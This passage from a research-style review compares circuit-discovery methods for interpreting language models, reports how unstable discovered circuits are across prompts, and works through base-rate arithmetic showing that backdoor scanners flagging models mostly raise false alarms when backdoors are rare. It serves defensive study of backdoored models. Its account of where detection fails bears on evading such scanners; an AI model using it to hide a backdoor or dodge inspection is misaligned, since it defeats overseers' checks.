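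Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit, so they could check individual connections against it. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44. Patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28, although it might be expected to be the most reliable method. They suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several. Too few examples would normally push a score towards 0.5, not below it, so there was probably another problem too.

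The benchmark also includes a method that doesn't intervene, but adds a connection when one component's output resembles another's input. Of the methods tested, it is the closest to functional connectivity. It did fairly well on the known circuit, scoring 0.71. On real tasks it usually did worse than methods that estimate the effect of interventions, and for Llama-3.1 on the Mary and John task it did worse than random circuits.

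Results also vary with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 small often varied between prompts by about half its average, and fast approximations of the effect often varied by more than their average. When they resampled the prompts and searched again, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, about the same as two seven-connection circuits that share five connections. Changing the analysis settings could reduce the overlap to less than 0.1.

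Variation between prompts is manageable if the search averages over enough of them. If the standard deviation of a connection's effect is half its average, 25 independent prompts are enough to estimate that average with a standard error of 10%. Much of the instability may come from the cut-off that decides which connections belong to the circuit, because a small error can move a borderline connection across it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, also describes connections whose effect changed sign, seeming to help with a task in one sample and hinder it in another. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), resampled the prompts and kept connections whose effect was consistently positive.

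Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. This seems a reasonable standard for claims about particular connections, but a model can have a stable mechanism that doesn't meet it. Makou and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of the connections specific to a frequency band appeared in all three repetitions of the search. But the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

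Their most encouraging result for trigger searches came from a control experiment in which they trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the search found circuits that differed in both structure and function. The search can therefore detect when a model really does switch circuits with context, at least in small models where the change is large and the researcher knows both cues.

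### When most models are clean

Someone who screens many models has to consider how common backdoors are. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it will flag 90 of the 100 with a backdoor and 999 of the 99,900 without one. The share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

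The same scanner would be much more useful on models that are already under suspicion. If one in ten of those models had a backdoor, 91% of its alarms would be correct.

Running a second scanner with the same error rates on the 1,089 flagged models could help. If its errors were independent of the first scanner's, it would flag 81 backdoored models and about ten clean ones, so 89% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. But a clean model with unusual connections may well be flagged by both scanners. If the second scanner repeated half of the first's false alarms, only 14% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored.

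The 1% false-positive rate also has to hold for a whole model, across all the triggers tested. If a scanner tries 100 candidate triggers, with a 1% false-positive rate for each and independent errors, it will wrongly flag about 63% of clean models. The permutation method can control the whole-model rate by taking the largest statistic across all candidate triggers as well as all connections.

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner's false-positive rate per model would have to be about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would require testing about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 13.
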